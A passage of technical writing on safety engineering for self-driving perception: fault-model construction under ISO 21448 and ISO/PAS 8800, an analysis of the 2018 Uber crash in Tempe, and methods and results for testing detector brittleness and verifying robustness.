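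Koopman has also proposed turning UL 4600 into something a regulator could enforce. In a May 2025 article in his newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, he discusses how to make the standard "objective and repeatable" for regulatory use. This is difficult because UL 4600 lets each developer define acceptable risk. Two assessors can disagree over whether the same argument about reflective jackets is convincing, and a regulator who wanted to refuse a permit because the argument was unconvincing would need a test that gives the same result whichever assessor applies it.

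## Writing brittleness into the fault model

Assessors can debate reflective jackets only if the developer has listed them as a possible source of error. Making that list takes four steps. The developer records every trained component and its safety requirement, works out how each component's output can be wrong, looks for the causes of each error and the road conditions that trigger it, and traces each error to what the vehicle might do as a result. Late discoveries often require the team to return to an earlier step.

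### Which components go on the list

Engineers often use a component's ASIL to decide whether it needs safety work. A component below ASIL A is rated QM (quality management), meaning that ordinary quality processes are enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) works through an example in which a QM rating hides a hazard.

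The paper's example is a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. Trained perception software judges whether the car is on a motorway. Suppose it mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, so the car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Under ISO 26262 the paper rates this S2 for severity (severe injury, survival probable), E2 for exposure (low probability) and C2 for controllability (normally controllable), which gives QM. ISO 21448 still requires the developer to assess the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are both above zero and the standard does not excuse a hazard for being rare.

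The paper, by employees of the chipmaker Qualcomm, assumes without calculating it that this risk is too high. Even so, when nobody can intervene, controllability becomes C3, and the same row of the ISO 26262 table gives ASIL A. A team that adapts a driver-assistance component for a driverless car should therefore not reuse the old rating.

The list should also include trained software that only checks other software, such as a network that warns when camera images look unfamiliar, because it can be brittle too. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, applies both to AI that performs a driving function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism.

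### The requirement each component carries

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) derives requirements for a stop-sign detector. The analysis starts with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles and divides it by the number of signs on the route to get an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate and the decision software determine how many frames must contain a detection, and the car's speed and brakes determine how far away the detections must begin. The detector must therefore find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 m, correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames where none exists, and place a sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

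If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector can meet the 95% figure while missing one sign in 20 in every frame. This is the same problem as with the jacket. At 10 frames a second, the 99% figure allows about six phantom signs a minute, so the requirement is safe only if later software discards isolated detections.

Abbaspour and colleagues' own sample requirements have a similar problem. They set a minimum of 99% correct answers about whether the car is on a suitable road, and a maximum of one wrong answer in ten hours. Their module calculates a score at least five times a second. If every score counts as an answer, 99% accuracy allows at least 1,800 wrong answers in ten hours.

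A better requirement also limits how errors cluster. Simon Burton, in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that "detect a pedestrian in the road" must be refined to specify who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, how much of the person may be hidden and how many consecutive errors the vehicle can tolerate. Mickle and Nelson (2025), in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar for engineers, give an example in which the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian in two consecutive frames must stay below one in a million per hour, and the developer must show that the data cover different types of pedestrian. The developer needs both parts because testing would show the jacket detector breaking the limit on consecutive misses only if somebody in the test data wore the jacket.

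Sometimes no target error rate exists yet for the AI component. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already derived this rate from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, but they have not done so for Level 3 systems. The team then has to derive it by working backwards from a collision.

### How an output can be wrong

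A pedestrian detector can miss a person or report one who isn't there. It can also give a real person the wrong class, such as "cyclist", or the wrong position. Testers can find all of these errors by comparing the detector's output for a single frame with the ground truth.

Other errors appear only over time. In flicker, a detection appears and disappears between frames, or its class changes, though no single frame looks alarming. A correct output can also arrive late, and the car in the running example travels 1.4 m in each tenth of a second.

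Misplaced confidence is an error in the score that a network gives its answer. Burton defines good scores as ones where about 80% of the detections scored 0.8 are correct. If scores are too high, the planner will act on objects that aren't there. If they are too low for some kinds of people, a filter that removes low-scoring detections will also remove correct detections of those people.

This list still omits cases in which the output is correct but the car is in danger, which an analyst looking only for wrong outputs would miss. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) adds them by sorting hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether developers expected that kind of behaviour. One of its examples is a lane-keeping system whose training data included no removed lane markings. After roadworks, the system precisely locates the old,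 half-erased line and steers the car into the neighbouring lane.

The four combinations also help developers choose a defence. Smith and colleagues suggest that developers can largely prevent the expected kinds during design, whereas the unexpected kinds require detection and recovery while the vehicle is running. They admit that the two kinds differ little in nature, and the boundary between them depends on what the developers happened to foresee. They intend developers to use the scheme alongside failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the established method in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and trace each one up to its consequences.

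### Root causes and triggering conditions

A fault-model entry such as "misses pedestrians" does not identify what to repair. Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a cause-and-effect chain, a set of root-cause classes and a way of classifying errors by their effect on safety. According to Mickle and Nelson's summary of these classes, an insufficiency in a trained model can come from the data, the design (for example, how training adjusts the network's parameters) or an incomplete requirement.

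For a pedestrian detector, the data are usually the place to start. They may have gaps, such as too few people wearing reflective strips. Labels may be wrong, for instance if some annotators marked a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and others as a cyclist. The network may have learned a spurious cue, such as treating any upright shape beside a kerb as a person, because this worked on the training images. Conditions on the road may also have changed since training, for example because a new style of coat became popular. A review of the old dataset will not find this problem, because the data were good when the team collected them.

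Analysts can easily confuse causes with effects. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI and lists brittleness, miscalibration and shortcut learning together as model failures. In Burton's chain, shortcut learning is a cause, brittleness is the resulting weakness in the model, and a miscalibrated score is one of the wrong outputs. A table that puts all three in one column will count the same problem several times and may leave its cause blank.

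Each cause also needs at least one triggering condition. The STEAM model in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), which builds on ISO 21448, helps to separate triggers from the other circumstances of an accident. For each circumstance, the analyst asks whether it affects what the sensors record and whether it affects how much harm a mistake will do. An obstacle's colour affects the camera image but not the physics of the crash. Low road friction makes a late stop worse but does not change the image. An obstacle's presence affects both the image and the harm. Only a circumstance that changes what the sensors record can be a trigger, so the jacket belongs in the trigger column and the wet road with the hazard.

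Burton arranges the chain like a bow tie, with the causes on the left, the model's insufficiency in the middle and the violated safety goal on the right. Design measures, such as collecting more night images, act on the left side. Measures in the running vehicle, such as a plausibility check, act on the right by catching an error before the car responds to it. Burton also asks analysts to note anything that weakens a measure. For example, collecting more images of people in strips is a poor plan if few such images exist.

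### Tracing missed frames to a collision

The last step connects an error to the vehicle's behaviour. The ISO/PAS 8800 draft leaves hazard analysis to other standards, so engineers take their list of hazards from work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They can find the hazardous behaviours by applying guide words such as "no", "less" and "more" to an intended action. For braking, the resulting behaviours are no braking, too little braking and braking harder than necessary.

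Engineers have long used fault trees, which place a harmful event at the top and its possible causes below. An ordinary tree treats each cause as an event that either happens or does not, which suits a broken wire but not a detector, whose danger lies in long runs of missed frames. STEAM therefore treats a sequence of errors as the unit of analysis. Its companion method, MoSAFE, builds a fault tree from these sequences, working backwards from the vehicle to the detector.

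Czarnecki and Kuwajima demonstrate it on a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle 117.5 m ahead. The car plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 m short. It can brake at up to 8 m/s² to make up for lost braking time. Using a mathematical model, they calculate the impact speed after braking interruptions of different lengths. The shortest total interruption that can cause contact is 1.97 s, and an S3 injury, the most severe class, becomes possible above 3.57 s.

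The timing of interruptions matters as well as their length. Two interruptions totalling about 4 s led to an impact at 6 m/s, as did a single 2.39 s interruption at the worst moment. The analysis therefore assumes the worst timing for any given total.

Next they ask what could interrupt the braking. In their model, braking stops exactly when the tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, reports that nothing is ahead. The tracker keeps following an object through a few missed detections, so it can compensate for the detector's misses but never add any. The planned stop takes 15 s, or 150 frames. If the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of those frames, the misses cannot cause a collision.

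The backward reasoning stops at the neural network, since nobody can calculate which images will make it miss 19 frames. Engineers must estimate the probability of such a miss by testing under each combination of conditions. The 19-frame allowance is also generous, because the example assumes perfect measurements of speed and distance, no reaction delay, and gentle planned braking.

The car in the running example can miss only five frames and still stop. If it misses the first six, it hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h. A requirement of "fewer than 19 missed frames" copied from the other scenario would permit a collision at close to full speed.

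### Five rows for the pedestrian detector

The table applies the four steps to the detector in the running example. The trigger in the top row comes from the IIHS tests, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Wrong output | Root cause | Triggering condition | What the car does | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian in every frame | Training data contain few people in reflective strips | Strips on dark clothing at night | Does not brake, and hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h | Training-data lead |
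| Class flickers between pedestrian and cyclist | Annotators labelled people pushing bicycles inconsistently | A person walks a bicycle across the road | Predicts the wrong path and brakes late | Tracking lead |
| Reports a pedestrian who is not there | Network relies on a spurious cue, an upright shape beside the kerb | Life-size figure on a bus-shelter advertisement | Brakes hard, and the car behind may hit it | Detector lead |
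| Places a pedestrian too far away | Training roads were flat, but the service area is hilly | Pedestrian stands uphill from the car | Brakes too gently | Camera lead |
| Gives a real pedestrian a low score | Nobody calibrated the scores for wet nights | Rain after dark | Filter discards the detection, and the car keeps its speed | Filter lead |

Each trigger describes a scene that testers can stage or search for in recordings, and each effect can include a number, such as six missed frames at 30 m in the top and bottom rows. The effect column may also point to a simple repair. In the bottom row, the network found the pedestrian, so the filter's threshold may be easier to change than the network. Testing and service on the road will add triggers that nobody thought of.

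### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded as the car approached at about 71 km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Class the software gave her | Path it predicted |
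|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
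| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected her early and continued to detect her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her class, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it could not tell that she was moving and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept one class long enough, it assigned her the usual goal for that class, which for vehicles and bicycles was to travel along their lane. It did not predict in either case that she would walk in front of the car.

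The system's changing classification of the pedestrian looks like brittleness, since she was walking steadily across a lit road and a person watching would have seen the same thing throughout. The NTSB did not establish why the classification kept changing. The system reported no sensor failures, and the investigators said that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system.

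Several design decisions by Uber's engineers, including discarding the tracking history, allowed the unstable classification to lead to a fatal crash. The software also had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, although it could have predicted her path from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

When the software detected the danger 1.2 s before impact, it suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms, and it did not alert the operator during that second. By then it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to reduce the impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

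Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures gives a stopping distance of about 41 m within those limits. The car was still about 50 m away 2.6 s before impact, so a correct prediction at that point could have prevented the crash. At 1.2 s it was about 22 m away. By the same calculation, braking at once would only have reduced the impact speed to about 56 km/h, because the braking force could not build up in time. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h.

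Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

After the crash, Uber modified its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, removed the braking suppression and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It then replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 s before the original impact and begun braking more than 4 s before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because the software included other changes, the result can't show how much keeping the history contributed.

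A fault list containing only "missed pedestrian" would not have covered this crash, because the software detected her. The flicker row would have helped, since its trigger is a person walking a bicycle across the road, and filling in its effect column requires working out what the prediction software does when the class changes. The simple tracker in the MoSAFE example can only hide errors, so an analyst who borrowed it would have missed the problem. The analysis therefore has to model the software actually in the car.

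Another row, for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, would have recorded the missing goal as an incomplete requirement. Uber had the information to write that row. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing midblock, and the operators' training covered such crossings. In Smith and colleagues' scheme, this was an expected situation with a wrong output, which developers can largely prevent during design.

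### Signs of a poor fault model

The clearest sign that a fault model treats brittleness too coarsely is a single entry reading "perception error". That entry would have been accurate for the Tempe crash, but it would not have led anyone to the discarded tracking history or the suppressed braking. It also encourages engineers to apply one remedy, usually more training data, to errors that need different ones.

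An entry that lists a cause but no trigger is harder to spot because the table looks full. A tester cannot stage "insufficient training data" on a track, whereas "too few people in reflective strips, at night" gives the tester a scene to stage and the data team examples to collect. A trigger without a cause is less serious, since testers can still reproduce the failure while someone looks for the reason.

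The owner column may also be empty or name a whole department. Flicker starts in classification but causes harm in prediction, so two teams can each expect the other to deal with it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists unclear escalation paths and weak change control among the conditions that determine whether anyone contains a technical failure. Under ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins describes it, the AI team must tell the engineers of the surrounding system when a component meets its requirements in only part of its input space, so someone has to be responsible for telling them.

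A fault tree's assumptions can also hide brittleness. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) links a trained sign detector to a malfunctioning alert. It assumes that the scene contains nothing that could be mistaken for the sign and that image processing adds no misleading changes. These simplifications are reasonable for illustrating a method, but they exclude conditions in which a brittle detector is likely to fail. A team that adapts the tree for a real vehicle should turn each assumption into a row of the table, with a trigger and an owner.

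## Testing how brittle a model is

Each row in the fault model, such as "reflective strips on dark clothing at night", describes a condition that testers can try. To learn whether it causes a particular detector to fail, they change the detector's input and compare the new output with the old one. The result means little unless they report what they changed, how far they changed it and which score they used, because it depends heavily on all three.

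### Choosing what to change, and how far

Most published tests alter the pixels of recorded images. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, catalogued 38 kinds of alteration from the research literature, including noise, blur, simulated weather and black patches that hide part of the scene. They kept 32, discarding those that can produce pictures no driver would see, such as an upside-down road, where a steering error has no bearing on safety.

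They set the range for each effect by eye, strengthening it until they could no longer understand the scene. They took the level just below that as the maximum and divided the range into five equal steps. This suits a test for brittleness, because a person can still interpret every picture. But a street can stay recognisable after a distant pedestrian has become too blurred to see, so testers of a pedestrian detector should ask whether a person could still find the pedestrian.

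Some tests go beyond that limit. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, simulate glare by brightening each pixel:

I′ = clip(I + α·255·exp(−d²/2r²))

Here I is the pixel's original value, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), d is its distance from the centre of the glare, and "clip" caps values at 255. They sample the radius r between 150 and 300 pixels and the strength α between 1.0 and 1.5. At the strongest setting, every pixel within about 270 pixels of the centre turns pure white, whatever its original value. A detector that misses a pedestrian inside that disc is not brittle, because the picture no longer contains the pedestrian.

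Each effect has to be simulated separately for lidar. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) imitate fog, rain or snow by deleting laser points at random, keeping a point at distance d with probability e^(−αd). With α at 0.03 per metre, 41% of the points survive at 30 m and 17% at 60 m, so the same fog removes a much larger share of the points on a distant pedestrian than on a car just ahead. They also add false points close to the sensor, where droplets would scatter the light back.

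Testers cannot rely on human eyesight to decide how much sensor misalignment to test, because nobody can tell from a picture that the camera has turned by one degree. That error still shifts the apparent position of an object 30 m away by about half a metre, which could make a pedestrian in the lane appear to be on the kerb, or the reverse. Testers can instead take the range from workshop tolerances and from measurements on cars that have been in service. When they shift a whole picture, they must also shift the expected bounding box by the same amount and keep the label "pedestrian" unchanged.

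Pixel filters cannot produce an unfamiliar object, so testers have to stage one, insert it into a scene or search recordings for it. Staging can turn up problems that nobody planned to look for. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, ran a self-driving golf cart on rollers facing a panel printed with the back of a car. The cart's trained detector often labelled the panel a "bed", probably because of the blank white space around the car, and mistook some laboratory equipment for a "fridge". The same detector had made no such mistakes in their fully simulated tests.

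### Choosing what to measure

Detection tests usually report average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, defined two summaries of how it changes. If P(c,s) is the score under corruption type c at severity s, then with N_c types and N_s severities

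mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P(c,s)

rPC = mPC / P_clean

Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average score on corrupted images, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) is mPC as a percentage of the clean score. A detector that drops from 40 to 20 has an rPC of 50%, and one that drops from 25 to 20 has an rPC of 80%. The second detector is less brittle, but it scores the same on corrupted images and worse on clean ones, so a developer should report the clean score, mPC and rPC together.

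The average can also hide a severe failure under one condition. Michaelis and colleagues use 15 corruption types at five severities, or 75 combinations. If a detector fails completely in one combination and keeps its usual score in the other 74, mPC falls by only about 1%. The report should therefore also give the lowest score and the condition that caused it.

The average and the minimum don't measure consecutive misses. The car in the running example can miss five frames in a row and still stop before reaching the pedestrian. Its testers should test the model on video of whole encounters, record the longest run of missed frames in each, and count the encounters in which that run exceeds five.

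An alteration to a test video has to last as long as it would on the road. Suppose that dirt on the lens makes the detector miss a pedestrian in 30% of the positions where the dirt might sit. If the test software moves the dirt to a new random position in every frame, the chance that the detector misses the pedestrian in all of the first six frames is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. Real dirt stays in place, so the chance could be close to 30%. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) avoids this error by keeping each corruption in place for a whole simulated route.

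### How the tests began

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) tests neural networks that steer directly from camera images. Nobody knows the correct steering angle for a photograph to which a tester has just added rain, so *DeepTest* checks that blur, weather or a small shift of the picture does not change the steering much. It flags any change larger than an adjustable tolerance. It flagged many, although a manual check found that some were false positives.

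In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018), a Carnegie Mellon team that included Pezzementi, Tabor, Wagner and Koopman tested several of the best person detectors then available on similarly altered images. They also simulated haze and defocus, using depth information from stereo cameras to make the effects more physically realistic. In some cases, performance collapsed after a change that a person could barely see.

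*Putting image manipulations in context* measures the damage in false alarms. If haze lowers a detector's score for a real person, developers can lower the score threshold to keep that detection, but this also lets through other weak detections. The worst examples come from a detector called MS-CNN under moderate blur and haze, where keeping the person would have meant accepting 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms per image. In a car that processes ten frames a second, a thousandfold rise could turn one phantom pedestrian every 100 seconds into ten every second. The team picked these examples because they were extreme, so they show how bad the damage can be, not how common it is.

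Wagner and Koopman's firm, Edge Case Research, developed this work into Hologram. Koopman's keynote *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes it as a tool that finds weak points in perception software by adding modest noise, even when the video is unlabelled. Labelling was the main expense, and according to Ansys (2020), a simulation company that built Hologram into one of its products, people need about 800 hours to label one hour of driving video.

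Hologram avoids labels by running the network on the raw video and on a slightly blurred or sharpened copy, then comparing the detections frame by frame. A small difference is normal, but a detection that weakens sharply or disappears marks a place where the network was close to failing. Analysts review only those frames and tag what they see, such as a stop sign in front of leafy trees, to look for a common trigger. Ansys claims this finds problems 30 times faster than manual analysis. The company also describes a detector that reliably found pedestrians along a city street but missed a construction worker in a neon yellow vest, because its training data contained no vests of that color.

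Michaelis and colleagues turned such experiments into a public benchmark. They corrupted the images in three standard collections, including Cityscapes, which consists of street scenes. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, a collection of fairly simple photographs, but only 33% on Cityscapes, where its AP fell from 36.4 to 12.2. Cityscapes contains many small objects, as does any road scene with pedestrians in the distance.

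### Camera, lidar and fused perception today

The 2019 results gave some reason to expect that better detectors would be less brittle. When Michaelis and colleagues enlarged the part of Faster R-CNN that extracts image features, its rPC on everyday photographs rose from 50% to 57%, and the best detector of the time reached 65%. Refining the later stages of the network improved the clean score but left rPC at about 50%.

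The pattern persisted seven years later. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) compares three recent versions of the YOLO detector with RT-DETR, a detector of a different design, on the same everyday photographs. All four lose accuracy in a similar way as the corruption becomes more severe. A newer version is therefore not evidence of robustness, and a developer who upgrades a detector has to repeat the tests.

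Lidar can hold up better than a camera in bad weather. *Safety2Drive* (2025) reports that, in the driving simulator CARLA, simulated weather and other corruptions harmed the lidar detector PointPillars less than the camera detector YOLOv5, whose performance dropped sharply in snow. The comparison covers only car detection at one medium severity, and the result may not hold for pedestrians, who return far fewer laser points than cars.

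A system that fuses several sensors may in practice depend on just one of them. Testers can check for this by corrupting each sensor alone and then all of them together. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) does this with 13 combinations of camera and lidar corruption. The study of simulated routes with lasting corruptions replays every route with the camera, the lidar, and then both degraded.

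In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) built one driving model in two versions, one with cameras only and one that fused cameras with lidar and radar, and calculated how often each version's planned path would hit something. In simulated fog, the camera-only version's collision rate rose from 0.18% to 0.29%, while the fused version's rose only from 0.14% to 0.17%. In simulated darkness, both rates rose by a factor of about 1.7, although the benchmark left the lidar data untouched because darkness does not affect lidar. This suggests that the fused version relied heavily on its cameras.

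### Models that drive

Liao and colleagues also compared older end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path, with vision-language models, which take images and text instructions and write out the path as text. They applied six corruptions (darkness, brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur) to recorded drives and averaged the results over three levels of severity.

| Model | Kind | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, worst corruption | Increase |
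|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Older end-to-end | 0.13% | 1.18% (motion blur) | 9.1 times |
| VAD | Older end-to-end | 0.22% | 0.89% (snow) | 4.0 times |
| DriveVLM | Vision-language, cameras | 0.29% | 0.50% (darkness) | 1.7 times |
| OpenEMMA | Vision-language, cameras | 0.58% | 0.58% (snow) | None |
| RoboDriveVLM | Vision-language, cameras, lidar and radar | 0.14% | 0.25% (darkness) | 1.7 times |

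By this measure the newer kind of model is much less brittle, but not always safer. OpenEMMA's collision rate hardly changed under corruption because it was already higher on clean data than UniAD's was in darkness or fog. Only RoboDriveVLM had both a low collision rate on clean data and a small increase under corruption, but its own designers ran the comparison. They also rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from published descriptions, so the originals might score differently.

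DriveVLM's text input also adds a weakness that UniAD does not have. When Liao and colleagues added random character errors to the instructions, DriveVLM's average path error rose from 0.69 m to 1.83 m, a larger increase than any of the six sensor corruptions caused.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested Alpamayo R1, a model from their employer NVIDIA that plans a path and explains it in words. They used 1,996 driving scenarios and eight changes in noise, lighting and fog. On clean images, the planned path was on average 2.00 m from the path actually driven, and under the heaviest noise this rose to only 2.30 m. But the plan differed from the model's own clean-image plan by more than 5 m in 18.8% of scenarios under the mildest noise and in 70.6% under the heaviest.

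That 5 m combines the differences at all 64 points of the path, so it corresponds to roughly 0.6 m at a typical point, and many of the changes were probably harmless. The comparison still shows that the average error can miss changes in the path. A path can move from one side of the recorded route to the other while staying the same distance from it, which leaves the average error unchanged.

Models that answer questions about a scene vary more. Mammen and colleagues tested five vision-language models on 1,117 questions about street scenes, using clean images and four types of corruption. Glare cut the accuracy of the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%, while Alpamayo 1.5, a later relative of the NVIDIA model, dropped from 50.0% to 45.1%. DriveFusionQA, which its developers had tuned for driving, gained a point, but it started with the lowest score of the five.

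Qwen's calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points in the glare. Accuracy fell by about the same amount, so the model's confidence must have stayed nearly unchanged. A planner that used this confidence to decide when to slow down would have received no warning.

Corrupting the images in questions from French driving-theory tests changed the same models' accuracy by about two points at most. These questions also test knowledge of driving, some of which a model can apply without seeing the picture clearly, so a stable score is weak evidence that the model can cope with a degraded image.

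All of these tests used recordings, in which the model's decisions do not affect its later inputs. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco checked whether such results carry over to a real car. They tested 72 camera and lidar alterations on recordings, then applied the ones their software could generate quickly enough to live sensor data in a Volkswagen Passat. The car drove at 20 km/h along a 450 m public street with parked cars. One of the two systems tested was a network that steered from camera images. The other grouped lidar points into objects by fixed geometric rules, so its results are not evidence about trained detectors.

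The recorded test did not predict well how the camera network would perform on the street. Steering error in the recordings correlated only moderately with the failure rate on the street (a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and none of the five most harmful alterations in the recordings was among the five most harmful on the street. Simulated raindrops caused eight times as much steering error in the recordings as a filter that sharpens edges and removes broad tones, but on the street the car finished the route with the strongest raindrops and crashed when the strongest filter was applied.

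The lidar results help explain why a small error in a recording can mean failure on the street. Under one kind of noise, the software kept 96% of its detections in the recording, but the car failed on the street at all three strengths tested. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked cars vanish and reappear between consecutive frames and suspect that even brief gaps were enough to cause collisions. Measuring how long the gaps lasted would have been more informative than the overall percentage.

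### Deliberate attacks

An attacker searches for the worst possible input instead of waiting for it to occur. Altering the school bus required access to the image file, but a physical attack places a pattern in the scene for the camera to photograph. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes patches that hide people from roadside pedestrian detectors. Against YOLOv5n, a small detector, the attack succeeded 83% to 88% of the time, depending on which parts of the method were used. The patches lowered the detector's confidence in sun, rain and fog and at night, and worked best in poor visibility.

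Attacks and ordinary conditions can compound each other. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports on a car approaching an adversarially altered stop sign in severe sun glare. The perception system never became reliable within the distance needed for safety, and small changes in the sun's height had large effects.

Standards nevertheless treat attacks and accidents separately. Car makers handle deliberate attacks under a cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, while ISO 21448 deals with conditions that arise by themselves. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) similarly divides robustness into security, where there is an attacker, and reliability, where there is none. The division matters for safety arguments because developers can estimate how often accidental conditions occur, such as pedestrians wearing reflective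 strips. They cannot estimate in the same way how often somebody will wear a patch designed to defeat their detector, since that depends on who wants to and whether the design has leaked.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj left adversarial attacks out of their tests for similar reasons. They argue that fog, rain and glare occur in routine driving, whereas attacks calculated from a network's internals remain largely confined to academic work. They also regard ODD conditions as the ones that ISO 21448 requires developers to cover. Still, an adversarial patch that fools a detector shows that the detector relies on features a person would ignore, and an ordinary jacket could disturb the same features. The security team should pass such findings to whoever maintains the fault model.

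### Proving robustness around an input

Testing can only sample, because even a small image has more possible alterations than anyone could try. Formal verification tries to cover all of them within a limit by mathematical proof. For a network f and an image x, local robustness with radius ε means that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

Changing each pixel by up to ε must not change the decision. An attacker searches for an altered image x′ that breaks this rule, and a verifier tries to prove that none exists.

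A very simple model shows how the proof works. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight, adds up the results and answers "pedestrian" if the total is positive. If every pixel can change by at most ε, the total can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose the total is 3 and the absolute weights sum to 200. When ε is 2/255, or two brightness levels, the total can fall by at most 1.6, so it stays positive and the answer is proven robust. When ε is 4/255, the total can fall by 3.1, so some altered image flips the answer.

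A neural network is harder to verify because its units are nonlinear. A common kind of unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The solver calculates upper and lower limits for each unit's input. If the input is always positive or always negative across the permitted range, the unit acts as simple multiplication, which the solver handles easily. If the input could be either, the solver may have to examine both cases, and the number of combinations can double with every such unit. The solver eventually proves that no permitted change alters the decision, finds an altered image that does, or runs out of time.

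In 2017, the solver Reluplex handled networks with 300 ReLU units, trained to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. By 2022, the annual solver competition included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Size alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, because the number of undecided units grows with ε and with the number of pixels that may change. Shafique and colleagues explain that, because networks are so complex, verifiers usually check limited regions of input rather than every possible input.

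Fog changes an image far more than these regions allow. Mammen and colleagues simulate it with I′ = (1 − α)I + α·255·M, where M is a pattern of haze between 0 and 1. Even at their lightest setting, with α at 0.4, a dark coat with a pixel value of 50 becomes 132 where the haze is thickest, a change of 82 levels. Raising ε to 82 levels would make the proof impossible for any good detector, because the permitted region would then include pictures in which the pedestrian is no longer visible. For example, if the coat has the value 50 and the wall behind it 130, raising the coat by 40 levels and lowering the wall by 40 makes both 90.

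A solver can instead treat α as the variable. For one photograph and one haze pattern, the formula describes a straight line of images from clear to foggy, and the solver can try to prove that the decision stays the same along the whole line. This is a stronger result than testing five severities, but it applies only to that photograph and that formula. Neither kind of proof covers photographs outside the chosen set, so if none of them shows a person in reflective strips, that case goes unchecked whatever the value of ε.

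### How tests go wrong

A network trained on a benchmark's simulated blur will score well on that blur but may remain brittle under any other. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on several distortions still performed poorly on new ones. They therefore ask developers not to train with the benchmark's 15 corruptions and supply four others for checking progress during development. The study of simulated routes with lasting corruptions applies the same principle by keeping its test routes out of training and including some severities beyond the training range.

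Training on altered images is legitimate if the final test uses something other than those images. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco retrained their steering network on simulated alterations, then tested it in the Passat with a wet road, mud on the windscreen, raindrops and low sun. The retrained network finished all 12 runs in those conditions, and the original finished one. The team trained and tested on the same street, though in different seasons, so we cannot tell from this experiment how the network would behave elsewhere.

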